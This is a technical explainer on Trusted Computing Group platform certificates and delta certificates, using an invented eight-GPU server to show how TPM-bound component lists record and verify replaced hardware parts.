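# Platform certificates and delta certificates for replaced server components

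## What a platform certificate is and who uses it

A platform certificate is a signed statement that a specific computer contains a specific security chip and, optionally, a listed set of parts. The manufacturer usually signs the first one. If someone later adds, removes or swaps a part, a delta certificate can record the change. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium that writes hardware security standards, publishes the specification for both.

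A server has eight GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI work, and one of them fails. A technician replaces it with another of the same model and returns the server to service. Some months later, the owner wants to know whether the machine still matches its records. It no longer matches the factory's list, because a serial number has changed, but the owner wanted that repair. It is more useful to check whether someone authorized to approve the new card did so, and whether that card is the one now in the slot.

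Comparing a server's serial numbers with a spreadsheet catches honest mistakes, but it is weak against anyone who wants to deceive the owner. In many devices the identifier is only a number in flash memory, which a user or an attacker can change or copy, as the Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) points out. Anybody who can edit the spreadsheet can also make it agree with the machine. Platform certificates replace the editable spreadsheet with a signed record. They also address copied identifiers through a key inside the machine's security chip, but only for the machine as a whole and not for the GPU's own serial number.

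### Signatures, certificates and authorities

A digital signature depends on two matching keys, which are large numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a document, the owner's software reduces it to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and computes the signature from the hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the document. The check fails if even one character has changed, and nobody without the private key can feasibly make a signature that passes.

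The same method can identify a machine. The challenger sends a nonce, a large random number, and the machine signs it with a private key that its hardware protects. The nonce is new each time, so an attacker can't reuse a recorded reply. A serial number lacks this protection because anyone who reads it can repeat it.

All of this assumes that the challenger knows whose public key it has, which a certificate can establish. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) defines a certificate as binding a subject's identity to a public key or to attributes, using X.509, the standard format that secure websites also use. The issuer fills in the fields and signs them. Most familiar certificates bind a name to a key, but an attribute certificate contains no public key for its subject and attaches facts to a holder that another certificate identifies. That suits a parts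 list because the parts can change while the key that identifies the machine stays the same.

A certificate authority is an organization that signs certificates. Checking its signature requires its public key, which may come in a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a key the checker already trusts. These links make up the issuer path. For platform certificates, the term "certificate chain" refers instead to a platform certificate followed by its delta certificates in order.

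Authorities also need a way to revoke, or withdraw, a certificate. They usually do this by publishing a signed list of certificates that nobody should rely on any longer. Version 1.1 of the profile (2020) gives several grounds for revoking a platform certificate: compromise of the certificate authority, replacement of the security chip or its identifying key, and reissue of that key's certificate. Swapping an ordinary part is not among them. Under the same version, a platform certificate should also not expire during the machine's normal life. The factory's certificate for the repaired GPU server can therefore be out of date but still valid, and a checker who looks only at the signature and revocation status will miss the repair.

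### The TPM and its endorsement key

The security chip is normally a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. Some processors provide the same functions in firmware, without a separate chip. A TPM holds keys that software cannot read out, and it signs reports about how the machine started. During startup, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it and passes the hash, called a measurement, to the TPM. The TPM folds each measurement into a register by the rule

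new value = H(old value ‖ measurement),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Software cannot simply set the register to a value of its choice, so a program that starts late cannot erase the measurement that an earlier program took of it. On request the TPM signs the registers with an attestation key, which it will not use to sign forged reports from outside.

This sequence has to begin with a part that nothing else checks. Such a part is called a root of trust, and its correct behavior has to be assumed. The TPM and the first code that takes a measurement are both roots of trust.

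Each TPM also has a unique endorsement key (EK), for which the TPM's maker normally issues a certificate. Most endorsement keys can decrypt but cannot sign, so the checker cannot use the simple exchange with a nonce. Instead, the checker encrypts a secret with the public half of the endorsement key and names the attestation key it wants to confirm. The TPM decrypts the secret and releases it only if that attestation key is in the same TPM. A correct answer therefore shows that the attestation key is in a TPM from a known maker.

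A genuine TPM moved from one server to another would still pass every test of its endorsement key, so those tests can't show which server it is in. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) does not cover how to recognize a legitimate TPM as the expected one in the expected device, and refers readers to the platform certificate for a solution. In that certificate, the issuer names the TPM's endorsement key certificate alongside the machine's make, model and version. This link is the issuer's statement about what it built or inspected, and does not physically prevent someone from moving the TPM.

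### Evidence and endorsement

The usual vocabulary for such checks comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The machine being checked is called the attester, and the information it reports about itself is called evidence. The verifier appraises that evidence against a policy. A relying party, such as the network the server is trying to join, acts on the verifier's result.

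The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) explains that a root of trust cannot create meaningful evidence about itself, since a badly made or fake one could produce the same report. Another party, called an endorser, has to vouch for it by signing claims called endorsements. Platform certificates and delta certificates are endorsements. In the GPU case, the server's report that a card with a certain serial number sits in a certain slot is evidence. The certificate that lists the card is a third party's claim about what the server should contain. The verifier needs both to check whether the card now in the slot is the one that should be there.

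Both a TPM's signed readings and an endorsement can be wrong. As Birkholz and colleagues note, a TPM does not inspect the machine around it; another component has to supply the values. Its signature protects a reading only after the TPM receives it, so it cannot correct one that was already false. An endorsement is only as trustworthy as its issuer. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the verifier's policy determines whether to trust the issuer of a platform or delta certificate, and the verifier accepts or rejects the contents on that basis. Two verifiers with different policies can therefore reach opposite decisions on the same delta certificate without either making an error.

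The Trusted Computing Group's overview groups the statements in a platform certificate by how well they can be checked. A reader can confirm the signature with cryptography alone and can check some other statements, such as the serial number, against the machine itself. For the rest, such as a claim that the device has passed a government security certification, the reader has to trust the signer. This includes approval of a repair, because software can read a replacement GPU's serial number but can't determine from the hardware who agreed to the swap.

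### Integrity after a repair

A repaired server can count as intact under a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The first volume of the NIST practice guide *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Diamond and colleagues, 2022) defines a device as having integrity on delivery if it is genuine and every change made to it was "authorized and expected." The volume defines provenance as the full history of a device from creation to ownership, including changes to the device or its components.

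Under this definition, a machine can differ from its factory list and still have integrity. The server with the new GPU keeps its integrity if the new card is genuine and the owner, or someone acting for the owner, knew of and approved the swap. It loses its integrity if an intruder exchanges the card for another genuine one of the same model, even if the machine runs exactly as before. It also loses its integrity if a technician installs a card that turns out to be counterfeit, even if the owner approved the change.

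A substituted part is one that somebody has installed in place of the declared part without the required approval, whether or not the part is genuine. An authorized replacement has the approval of a party whom the verifier's policy allows to give it. A delta certificate adds an entry to the machine's provenance and gives the verifier a reason to treat the change as authorized. The strength of that reason depends on what the signer did before signing. The second volume of *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) mentions creating a delta certificate to indicate an authorized modification as one possible response when a check finds a mismatch. If an administrator does this merely to clear the alarm, the certificate will make a substituted part look approved.

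### Who issues the certificates and who uses them

Manufacturers issue most initial platform certificates. Version 1.1 advises issuers not to produce one unless they are satisfied that the machine contains the TPM named in the certificate. In version 1.1, delta certificates are expected to come mainly from system integrators, which assemble machines out of other companies' parts, and from resellers that modify machines before selling them. For example, one company might build and certify a main board, a second might build a server around it, and a reseller might add network cards. Each would sign for its own contribution.

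The Trusted Computing Group's current description is broader and allows any entity to issue a platform certificate. Diamond and colleagues likewise allow for customers who create their own signed records as a baseline for checking machines in the field. A repair company, or the owner of the GPU server, could therefore sign for the new card. This is convenient, but a valid signature alone proves little, since an attacker can also generate a key and sign a certificate. The verifier's policy therefore has to list the issuers it accepts and, ideally, the kinds of change it accepts from each.

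Version 1.1 names two main recipients of platform certificates. One is an authority that certifies TPM keys, called an attestation CA or, in older documents, a Privacy-CA. Before issuing a certificate for a TPM's attestation key, it can check the platform certificate to learn what sort of machine the TPM belongs to, and it can copy fields from the platform certificate into the new one. Later checkers can then rely on the attestation key's certificate without seeing the endorsement key, which they could use to track the machine permanently.

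The other user is an enterprise with many machines to set up. It usually knows the serial numbers of the machines it bought, and the platform certificate links each serial number to an endorsement key certificate. This lets the enterprise remotely send confidential material, such as keys for its private network, to the right machines. Version 1.1 requires the serial number field for this purpose, though the field is otherwise optional.

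Enterprises can also use the certificates to inspect deliveries. Diamond and colleagues describe an administrator who receives a computer through a channel that nobody can verify, such as a retail store, and wants to confirm its origin and contents before putting it into service. They also cover repeated checks while the machine is in use, which would reveal a replaced GPU. In their fictional example, a company hurries to install replacement servers from a reseller it has dealt with before. The servers run 25 percent slower than the old ones and contact unfamiliar addresses abroad, and an investigation finds counterfeit components and embedded malware. The example is relevant to repairs because nobody checked the parts in an authorized purchase from a familiar seller.

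Some owners need only a DevID, a simpler certificate that follows the IEEE 802.1AR standard. It identifies the machine and its maker and works with ordinary network security protocols. The Trusted Computing Group's overview recommends platform certificates where several companies have handled a machine or where its security properties matter. It also warns that common cryptographic software often lacks support for attribute certificates, and that a long list of claims does not help a verifier that cannot assess them.

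### Versions of the profile

The rules for platform certificates have changed between versions of the specification, so it matters which version a rule comes from. The Trusted Computing Group published version 1.0 in January 2018 as the *TCG Platform Attribute Credential Profile* (2018). Version 1.1, of 10 April 2020, replaced the word "credential" with "certificate" and introduced the delta certificate. Version 2.0 followed on 29 July 2024, and version 2.1, the current one, on 27 January 2026. *A Mechanism for Encoding Differences in Paired Certificates* (Bonnell, Gray and colleagues, 2025), an expired IETF proposal, uses the term "delta certificate" with an unrelated meaning.

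Version 1.1 of the profile removed, as redundant, the option of issuing a platform certificate as an ordinary public key certificate and left only the attribute form, but version 2.1 permits both. Version 1.1 was also written around the TPM, whereas version 2.1 accepts other roots of trust, including DICE, a lighter scheme that manufacturers can build into small processors. The NIST guide dates from 2022, so it describes platform certificates under the older rules.

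## How the certificate ties a component list to one server

A platform certificate lists a server's parts and names that server's TPM in the same signed document. Naming the TPM ties the list to that one machine rather than to every server built to the same design.

This section uses an invented server with one main board (B1), one TPM (T1), eight GPUs (G1 to G8) and 32 memory modules (M1 to M32). Each label is also the part's serial number. A real server would also have processors, drives, network cards and power supplies, but these 42 parts are enough to show how the certificate works. The manufacturer lists all 42 in a version 1.1 certificate before shipping the server.

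The main fields of that certificate would look like this:

| Field | Content for the example server |
|---|---|
| Holder | A reference to the certificate for T1's endorsement key |
| Targeting Information | References to further endorsement key certificates, if T1 has more than one |
| Issuer | The manufacturer's name |
| Serial Number | A number that identifies this certificate |
| Validity | The dates between which the certificate applies |
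| Subject Alternative Names | The server's manufacturer, model and version, and optionally its serial number |
| Security Assertions | Claims about the root of trust, such as a government security evaluation |
| Platform Configuration | The 42 component entries |
| Certificate Policies | The web address of the issuer's policy, in plain language |
| Signature | The manufacturer's signature over all the other fields |

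The certificate's own serial number has no connection with the server's serial number or with those of the parts.

### The Holder field

The Holder field identifies T1's endorsement key certificate by its serial number and the name of the authority that issued it. Under version 1.1, the Trusted Computing Group requires the platform certificate's issuer to use this form of reference, called BaseCertificateID. The field does not contain the endorsement key itself, so the verifier has to obtain the endorsement key certificate separately and check that its issuer and serial number match the Holder field.

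A match alone is weak evidence, because anyone can set up a certificate authority with the same name as a TPM maker and issue a certificate with the right number. The verifier must therefore also follow the issuer path of the endorsement key certificate up to a TPM maker it trusts. It can then challenge T1 with an encrypted secret, as described earlier. If T1 returns the correct secret, the verifier knows that T1 is the TPM the manufacturer named.

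A TPM can have several endorsement keys, such as one for each of two encryption methods, and each key has its own certificate. Holder can refer to only one of these certificates. Version 1.1 requires the issuer to list references to the remaining mandatory ones, in any order, in an extension called TargetingInformation. The issuer may also use this extension for optional certificates, such as one that the server's owner has issued for T1. The name is confusing because the general standard for attribute certificates uses this extension to limit where a certificate can be used. Version 1.1 also requires the issuer to mark the extension as critical, which means that software must reject the platform certificate if it cannot process the extension. A verifier whose software lacks this support may therefore reject a valid platform certificate because T1 has two keys.

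### How far the binding reaches

If a thief removes all eight GPUs from the server, T1 still answers the challenge correctly and the manufacturer's signature is still valid, because neither check involves the GPUs. The verifier will detect the theft only if it also inventories the machine and compares the result with the list.

Cryptography therefore connects the certificate to no component in the server except T1. The verifier can connect T1 to G1 only by relying on the manufacturer's statement that both were in the same machine when it signed the certificate.

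The manufacturer's statement also covers some parts more firmly than others. Under version 1.1 of the Trusted Computing Group's profile, the issuer asserts that the machine incorporates a TPM and a root of trust for measurement as the relevant specification requires. The issuer also vouches for what the profile calls the trusted building block, which in a PC can include the first code that takes a measurement and the connection between the main board and the memory that stores that code. The security claim therefore involves the main board B1, while the GPUs and memory modules appear only in the component list, which the issuer may omit.

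### The component entry

Each part in the list has an entry with a fixed set of possible fields. Version 1.1 requires only the manufacturer, the model and the class, which is a code for the type of part. The table shows entries for one GPU and one memory module. The names and model numbers are invented, but the class codes come from the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Component Class Registry* (2023).

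| Field | Rule in version 1.1 | Entry for G1 | Entry for M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Required | 0x00010006 (GPU) | 0x0006001D (DDR5 memory) |
| Manufacturer | Required | Example Graphics | Example Memory |
| Model | Required | EG-80 | EM-64 |
| Serial number | Optional | G1 | M1 |
| Revision | Optional | 02 | Absent |
| Manufacturer's registered number | Optional | Absent | Absent |
| Field-replaceable | Optional | True | True |
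| Network addresses | Optional | Absent | Absent |
| Link to the component's own certificate | Optional | Absent | Absent |
| Web address of that certificate | Optional | Absent | Absent |

The manufacturer's registered number comes from a public registry of organizations and prevents confusion when one company's name is spelled in several ways. The field-replaceable flag indicates whether someone can exchange the part outside the factory, but a verifier should not take a true value as authorization for a new part. The network address field can contain an Ethernet, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth address, so it is useful for a network card but not for most memory modules. The format also has a status marker, which issuers may use only in delta certificates.

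The entry has no field for the slot, so if a technician swaps G1 and G2, the machine still matches its list. For most owners this is probably an advantage, since it avoids a false alarm. An owner who cares about the position of each card could ask the issuer to record it as a platform property, a free-form name-value pair that the profile also allows. The version 1.1 entry also has no dedicated field for the component's firmware or for a key inside the component.

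Version 1.1 lets the issuer give a web address for the component list and, optionally, a hash of the document at that address. If the hash is missing, anyone who controls the website can change the list without affecting the signature on the certificate. A verifier that depends on the list should require the hash.

### When the serial number is missing

The serial number is optional, yet for repairs it is probably the most important field in the entry. Without it, the 32 entries for the memory modules would be identical. The declared list would then amount to

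32 × (DDR5 memory, Example Memory, EM-64).

A verifier could still count the modules to find a missing one, and could notice a module from another manufacturer or of another model. But if someone replaced M1 with another EM-64, the list would still match the machine, and the verifier could not detect the replacement, whether or not it was authorized.

If the list includes serial numbers, the same swap causes a mismatch, because the list has M1 and the machine now reports M33. This makes more work for the owner, since every ordinary repair now needs an explanation. Without serial numbers, a technician could exchange identical parts without causing a mismatch. An owner who only wants to know that a server has the right kind of memory may prefer the shorter entry, but detecting an exchanged part requires the serial number. Even then, a dishonest supplier may still be able to copy the number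 onto another part.

Other fields can sometimes help identify a component when its serial number is missing. A network card's address is normally unique, and a revision number narrows the range of parts that would fit, but not to a single part. Issuers may well omit serial numbers in practice. NSA Cybersecurity's *Tutorial*, part of the documentation for a program that creates platform certificates, shows a sample component list for a laptop, containing one firmware entry and one drive entry. The sample includes the laptop's serial number but not the drive's, so a different drive of the same model would match it.

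### "Not security related"

In version 1.1, the Trusted Computing Group says a verifier can check components cryptographically, through their own certificates, and confirm that they have not changed since the machine was built. Detecting a substituted GPU this way is a security use, yet the same document describes the platform configuration, which contains the component list, as properties that are "not security related."

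The phrase probably distinguishes the component list from the Security Assertions field, where the issuer reports evaluations of the root of trust. The list is no less protected against tampering, since the signature covers both the list and the Holder field.

The phrase does affect how much the issuer has promised. Version 1.1 advises issuers to be sure of the TPM before signing, but it gives no similar advice about the GPUs or memory in a manufacturer's original certificate. A manufacturer could apparently meet the profile's rules for the list by running an inventory program on the finished server and signing the output. Another manufacturer might scan each part on the assembly line and compare it with its purchase records. Both certificates would have the same format, and a verifier could not tell from the component entries which manufacturer had checked the parts more thoroughly.

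A relying party should therefore look first in the issuer's certificate policy for how the issuer established what was in the machine. Version 1.1 requires each certificate to include a web address for this policy. If the policy does not explain the issuer's method, the owner can ask for an explanation in the purchase contract. Without either, the owner should treat the list as a signed inventory and not as a guarantee that each part is genuine.

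In its summary of version 2.1, the Trusted Computing Group describes a platform certificate in stronger terms, as an assertion that a machine contains its roots of trust, its trusted building blocks and a specific set of components. It also connects the component list with recent calls for a hardware bill of materials, an itemized record of what a product contains. This gives the list a more prominent role, but the verifier still depends on the issuer for the list's accuracy.

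### Certificates for the components themselves

The optional link in a component entry lets an issuer build a tree of certificates. Suppose the maker of B1 sells it as a finished board and has issued a platform certificate for it, with entries for the chips on the board. The server manufacturer can then reference that certificate in its own entry for B1 instead of listing the chips again or vouching for parts it never inspected.

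Version 1.1 lets the issuer refer to a component's certificate either by a hash of its signature or by that certificate's issuer name and serial number. The hash is more specific because it matches only one signature. With the name and serial number, the verifier relies on the component certificate's issuer to use each serial number only once, as version 1.1 requires.

To check the tree, the verifier finds the certificate for B1, checks its signature and issuer, and reads its component list. It repeats this for each listed part that has its own certificate, until it reaches parts that have none. Each certificate in the tree may have a different issuer, so the verifier's policy has to cover the board maker as well as the server manufacturer.

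A tree describes the whole machine and its smaller and smaller parts at one point in time, while a certificate chain records changes to the machine over time. A server can have both.

The tree makes it clearer who is responsible for each statement, but its links connect documents, not hardware. If someone replaces B1's neighbor G1 with a card that has a copied serial number, a certificate for G1 will match the copy as well as it matched the original, unless the card contains a key that the verifier can challenge. Version 1.1 also limits which parts can have a platform certificate, since the Holder field in every such certificate must refer to a TPM's endorsement key certificate. This requirement suits a board with a TPM much better than a memory module.

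### Component class registries

A verifier can compare a component list with a machine only if the list and the data read from the machine describe each part in the same way. But one program may report a drive's maker by name, another may use a code number, and a third may add spaces at the end of the model number. A component class registry reduces this problem by defining the class codes and, in some cases, specifying where software has to read the other values. Each entry in the list identifies the registry that its issuer used.

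Two of the three registries that version 1.1 named were placeholders for future documents. The Trusted Computing Group's summary of version 2.1 names four:

- The TCG registry, which covers parts of all kinds.
- The SMBIOS registry, based on tables in which a computer's firmware describes the hardware.
- The PCIe registry, based on the connection standard that GPUs and other fast cards use.
- The storage registry, for drives.

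The TCG registry uses four-byte codes, in which the first two bytes give a category and the last two give a type within it. In G1's code, 0x00010006, the category 0x0001 means a processor and the type 0x0006 means a GPU. The Trusted Computing Group does not require issuers to give the type, so one manufacturer could list G1 as a GPU and another could list it as a general processor, 0x00010000. A verifier that required identical codes would report a difference between two accurate descriptions of the same card. The registry has also moved the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer through which administrators control a server remotely, from the memory category to the controller category, giving it a new code and deprecating the old one.

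The TCG registry gives no guidance on the rest of the entry, but the Trusted Computing Group's *Storage Component Class Registry*, from January 2024, specifies which pieces of a drive's own identification data belong there. It covers drives that use ATA, SCSI or NVMe, the three main standards for communicating with drives. The issuer removes padding spaces from text values for ATA and NVMe drives but keeps every character for SCSI drives. These rules matter because serial numbers that differ by a single space won't match when a computer compares them.

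The same document warns verifiers about byte order. Numbers in the storage registry have the most significant byte first, while another Trusted Computing Group specification allows the opposite order in measurements of PCIe devices. A program that doesn't account for this difference can read a correct value's bytes in the wrong order and report a mismatch.

An issuer can choose a different registry for each component, and even the storage registry leaves some fields optional. In the sample laptop list from NSA Cybersecurity, the drive entry uses the storage registry and gives the manufacturer as "1C5C:1C5C:ACE42E" instead of a company name. A verifier that reads the drive by the same rules can match that string reliably, but an administrator who compares it with an invoice will need help.

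The Trusted Computing Group explains that registries let an issuer convey how it collected the information about a device. This helps in weighing an entry, because the information often comes from the device itself. If a drive already had a false serial number when the manufacturer read it, the manufacturer will have signed that number, and the drive will match its entry at every later check. A match shows that the drive still reports what it reported in the factory, which is good evidence against a later swap but not against an original counterfeit.

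### Traits in version 2

The entry in version 1.1 is fixed, so the Trusted Computing Group must change the format before it can hold a new kind of fact. The 2.x profile replaces the fixed entry with a list of traits, which are small records that each contain one fact and the labels software uses to interpret it.

NSA Cybersecurity, part of the US National Security Agency, reproduces the profile's 2.x definitions in the documentation for paccor, its program for creating platform certificates. This documentation is a secondary source. According to NSA Cybersecurity's *Which Spec Version?*, paccor treats versions 2.0 and 2.1 as one family, so its documentation does not show which version introduced a particular rule.

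According to NSA Cybersecurity's *All Classes and Interfaces*, a trait contains these parts:

- An identifier for the format of the value, such as text or a public key.
- A category, which indicates what the value describes, such as a model name.
- The registry to use when matching the value.
- An optional description and an optional web address for it.
- The value itself.

G1's entry would become a list of four or more traits, including the class code 0x00010006, the manufacturer, the model and the serial number. The manufacturer could then add facts that did not fit in the older entry. The definitions include traits for a country of origin, the result of a government security evaluation, and a certificate or public key. The certificate or key trait could be important for GPUs that contain their own keys. Another trait can hold a complete entry in the version 1.1 style, which may help manufacturers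 that already have tools for the older format.

This flexibility makes the verifier's work harder. NSA Cybersecurity defines a component entry as a list of one or more traits. That structure alone does not require an issuer to name the manufacturer and model, so any such requirement has to come from a separate rule in the profile or from the verifier's policy. A verifier's software may also encounter a trait type it does not recognize, and the verifier's policy has to determine whether to ignore the trait or reject the certificate. Converting a certificate's data to the older format does not fully solve these problems, because some 2.x content has no exact equivalent in that format.

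The definitions also omit the version 1.1 field for keeping the component list at a web address. If the profile itself has no substitute for that field, the list has to be inside the signed certificate, and a missing hash is no longer a problem.

Software has to determine which version of the specification applies before it can read an entry. NSA Cybersecurity's *Credential Specification Version Attribute* shows that a certificate can give the version as three numbers, such as 1, 1 and 19 for version 1.1, revision 19, or 2, 1 and 0 for version 2.1. Older certificates may lack these numbers because version 1.1 lists the field as mandatory in its overview but only as recommended in its detailed format. However, the component list has its own format identifier, which also differs between 1.1 and 2.x.

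### Roots of trust other than a TPM

According to the Trusted Computing Group, version 2.1 accepts roots of trust other than a TPM and lets a certificate name more than one. A server's certificate could then name several parts that can each prove their own identity.

The reasoning about the GPUs is the same whatever the root of trust is. If the certificate names a DICE device instead of T1, the verifier can challenge that device to confirm it is the one the issuer meant, but must still rely on the issuer's statement that G1 was in the same machine. The binding becomes stronger only for parts that hold their own keys, and only if the verifier tests those keys.

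The 2.x definitions from NSA Cybersecurity also add the baseboard management controller to the list of roots of trust that an issuer can record as taking the first measurement. Version 1.1 had only a general value for a root outside the main processor system. The issuer can now accurately describe a server where the management controller starts first and checks the main firmware.

### Attribute certificates and key certificates

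The example server's certificate is an attribute certificate, the only form that version 1.1 allows. Version 2.x also allows key certificates, which contain the subject's public key and the facts about the machine. Under 2.x, an issuer can also produce delta certificates in either form.

The choice depends mainly on how long the facts will remain true. The Trusted Computing Group recommends an attribute certificate when the attributes have a different lifecycle from the key. Most servers fit this description, since the owner can expect to replace some GPUs and memory modules during the life of T1's endorsement key.

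The two certificates usually have different issuers, too. The TPM's maker certifies T1's endorsement key before anyone knows which server T1 will go into, so it can't include a parts list. The server manufacturer knows the parts but did not make the TPM. With a separate attribute certificate, the server manufacturer can sign the parts list and leave the endorsement key to the TPM's maker.

A key certificate is a better fit for a machine whose parts will rarely change, such as a sealed network device, particularly if the same company creates the key and assembles the hardware. The verifier then obtains and checks one document instead of two, and ordinary security software is more likely to support its format. But after the first repair, the certificate's component list is out of date while the key is still good, so the issuer has to certify the same key again with a new list or add a delta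 certificate. For a server with eight GPUs and 32 memory modules, this could happen several times before the key needs any attention.

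## How a delta certificate records a replaced part

When G5, one of the example server's eight GPUs, fails and a technician replaces it with G9, the manufacturer's certificate still lists G5. A delta certificate corrects the list by recording only the change, so the company that installed G9 can sign for that one card without vouching for the other 41 parts.

The version 1.1 rules for delta certificates still matter because NSA Cybersecurity's program for creating platform certificates, *paccor*, produces version 1.1 certificates by default. The Trusted Computing Group's summary of version 2.1 gives delta certificates the same purpose as before but does not cover the detailed rules for issuing them. The group published corrections to version 1.1 in December 2021 and March 2022, and to version 2.0 in July 2024. Because a rule may have changed, anyone building a tool should check the original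 1.1 rules against these corrections and the full text of version 2.1.

### Issuing the certificate

The issuer first identifies the base certificate, which the delta will amend. For the server's first repair, this is the manufacturer's platform certificate, and for a later repair it is the newest delta. Under version 1.1, the Trusted Computing Group requires the issuer to put the base's issuer name and certificate number in the Holder field. Holder identifies the TPM in a platform certificate but another certificate in a delta. A verifier must therefore follow the chain back to the platform certificate to find out that the change belongs to the server with T1.

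The issuer then lists only the parts that changed. Each entry has a status marker of added, modified or removed. Platform properties, which are free-form name-value pairs, use the same markers.

Next, the issuer copies the server's manufacturer, model and version from the base, along with the server's serial number and the manufacturer's registered number if the base includes them. Under Version 1.1, all of these values must match the base. They help a verifier reject a delta that belongs to another machine, but only the optional serial number distinguishes two servers of the same model and version.

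Finally, the issuer sets the dates and signs. The main fields of the delta for G9 would look like this:

| Field | Content of the delta for G9 |
|---|---|
| Holder | The manufacturer's name and the number of its platform certificate |
| Issuer | The repair company's name |
| Serial Number | A number that identifies this delta |
| Validity | From the date of issue to the platform certificate's expiry date |
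| Subject Alternative Names | The same values as in the platform certificate |
| Certificate Type | Delta platform certificate |
| Platform Configuration | G5, removed; G9, added |
| Certificate Policies | The web address of the repair company's policy |
| Signature | The repair company's signature over all the other fields |

Platform certificates and deltas have the same text label under version 1.1, so software needs a separate code for the certificate type to tell them apart. The profile makes this code mandatory for deltas in two places but only recommends it in a third. An issuer should always include it, because without it a program might read the delta for G9 as a complete platform certificate for a machine with two parts.

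### What the issuer has to check

Version 1.1 requires the issuer of a delta to verify that the delta adequately represents the changes to the machine and refers to the right base. As written, this gives a repair company a clearer duty to check the parts it signs for than the factory had. But the duty is only to make an accurate record, so the company can fulfill it by confirming that G9 is the card now in the server, without finding out whether G9 is genuine or whether the owner agreed to the swap.

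The issuer must also leave the manufacturer's claims intact. A delta certificate is unsuitable if the repair invalidates the security claims about the trusted building block, breaks the server's compliance with the platform specification the manufacturer named, or alters the TPM. Replacing a GPU or a memory module normally does none of these, but a repair that also changed the code that takes the first measurement could invalidate the security claims.

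Version 1.1 bars both the security assertions and the platform specification from a delta certificate, so the issuer cannot include new security claims and the manufacturer's original claims continue to apply. A verifier gets no new statement that those claims are still true after the repair and has to rely on the repair company to have followed the rule. This is reasonable for a GPU swap but less reassuring after extensive work by a company that does not know how the manufacturer designed the board.

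According to the profile's overview, a delta must have the same expiry date as its base, but according to its detailed format, a delta only should not expire earlier. Both rules probably exist because, if the delta for G9 expired first, a verifier that ignored expired certificates would return to the factory list and treat G9 as the wrong card. A delta that outlasted its base would be of little use, since the verifier needs both. The safest choice is to copy the base's expiry date and time exactly.

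### The sample delta certificate

The annex to version 1.1 contains a sample platform certificate, with Intel as its issuer, and a sample delta from a company called XYZ Integrator. The values are only illustrative. The base lists two parts, and the delta has three entries:

| Part | Serial number | Revision in the base | Revision in the delta | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC OEM WR06X7871FTL | A5555-999 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Removed |
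| Component Corp XT98287LL | F981-01 | Not listed | 2.1 | Added |
| XYZ OEM LMBT3904DW1T1G | C5555-555 | 3.1 | 4.0 | Modified |

The removed part and the added part have different class codes, so this is not a like-for-like replacement such as G5 to G9. The modified part keeps its serial number, and its entry marks it as not field-replaceable, so the integrator probably updated it in place. The modified entry contains the new revision but not the old one, so a verifier has to find the old entry by matching the fields that did not change.

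The sample repeats the removed part's full entry, including its network addresses and the link to that part's certificate, so the delta is larger than its base (2,711 bytes versus 2,460). A delta saves space only when the list of unchanged parts is long, as it is for the example server.

The integrator also changed information outside the component list. It added one platform property and changed another, AMT, from true to false. The delta leaves out a third property, vPro, which therefore keeps its old value. The delta also has a new web address for the expected startup measurements. This could matter after a GPU replacement, because the verifier would need different reference values if the new card has different firmware.

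The sample also includes a new web address for the component list. The profile requires a status marker when such an address changes, but the format has no place for one. A verifier would presumably treat the new address as a replacement for the old one. The sample leaves out the optional hash of the list.

The sample may mislead developers who use it to test their software. The delta expires on the same date as its base but 23 seconds later, so it would fail an exact comparison of times. The two certificates also have the same identifier for the issuer's signing key even though different companies issued them, which looks like a copying error.

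### Computing the new declared list

A verifier reads the platform certificate's list and applies each delta to it in order, starting with the oldest. Version 1.1 does not give a formula, but the status markers imply this rule:

new declared list = old declared list − removed entries + added entries.

A modified entry counts as a removal of the old version and an addition of the new one.

When the example server is repaired, the verifier starts with a list of 42 entries. It removes the entry for G5 and adds one for G9, so the new list also has 42 entries. The declared GPUs are now G1, G2, G3, G4, G6, G7, G8 and G9. If the machine reports those eight serial numbers, the GPUs match the list. If it still reports G5, either the technician never made the swap or someone has reversed it.

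Before removing an entry, the verifier should check that the old list contains it. If a delta removes a card that isn't on the list, that points to a mistake or an earlier unrecorded change. Version 1.1 does not spell out this check, but it takes little work and catches several problems that can arise in a chain.

Recording the replacement of G5 as a removed entry and an added entry, as the sample does for its exchanged parts, lets the verifier tell which card was replaced. The issuer might instead use a single modified entry, on the view that the server still has an EG-80 card and only the serial number has changed. Version 1.1 does not clearly forbid this. But the entry would contain the new serial number, G9, and not the old one, and it has no field for the slot, so the verifier could not tell which of the eight EG-80 cards on the old list to replace.

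### A memory module without a serial number

Suppose the platform certificate has no serial numbers for the memory modules, so its 32 EM-64 entries are identical. A technician then replaces M1 with M33, another EM-64.

If the repair company omits serial numbers as well, the delta removes one EM-64 and adds one EM-64. The new list still has 32 − 1 + 1 = 32 identical entries. The delta is evidence that someone exchanged a memory module, but a verifier cannot use it to check that M33 is now in the server or to detect another exchange next month. It is also not clear that version 1.1 allows this delta, because a delta may include only what has changed, and none of the recorded fields differ between the old part and the new one.

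The repair company could record the serial number of the new module. The declared memory would then be

31 × (DDR5 memory, Example Memory, EM-64) + 1 × (DDR5 memory, Example Memory, EM-64, M33).

Now the verifier can look for M33, but it still can't tell which of the original modules the technician removed. If someone later takes out M7 and puts the faulty M1 back, the server still matches the list because it has M33 and 31 other EM-64 modules.

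Recording the old module's serial number can cause a different problem. The delta would remove "EM-64, M1", but the base has no entry with that serial number. A verifier that requires an exact match would reject the delta. A more lenient verifier might let an entry without a serial number match any number, remove one of the 32 entries and produce a sensible list. Version 1.1 does not define how to match a removed entry with an entry in the base, so one verifier could accept a delta that another rejects.

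The software also has to count repeated entries. If a programmer stores the list as a set, in which each item occurs only once, the 32 identical entries become one.

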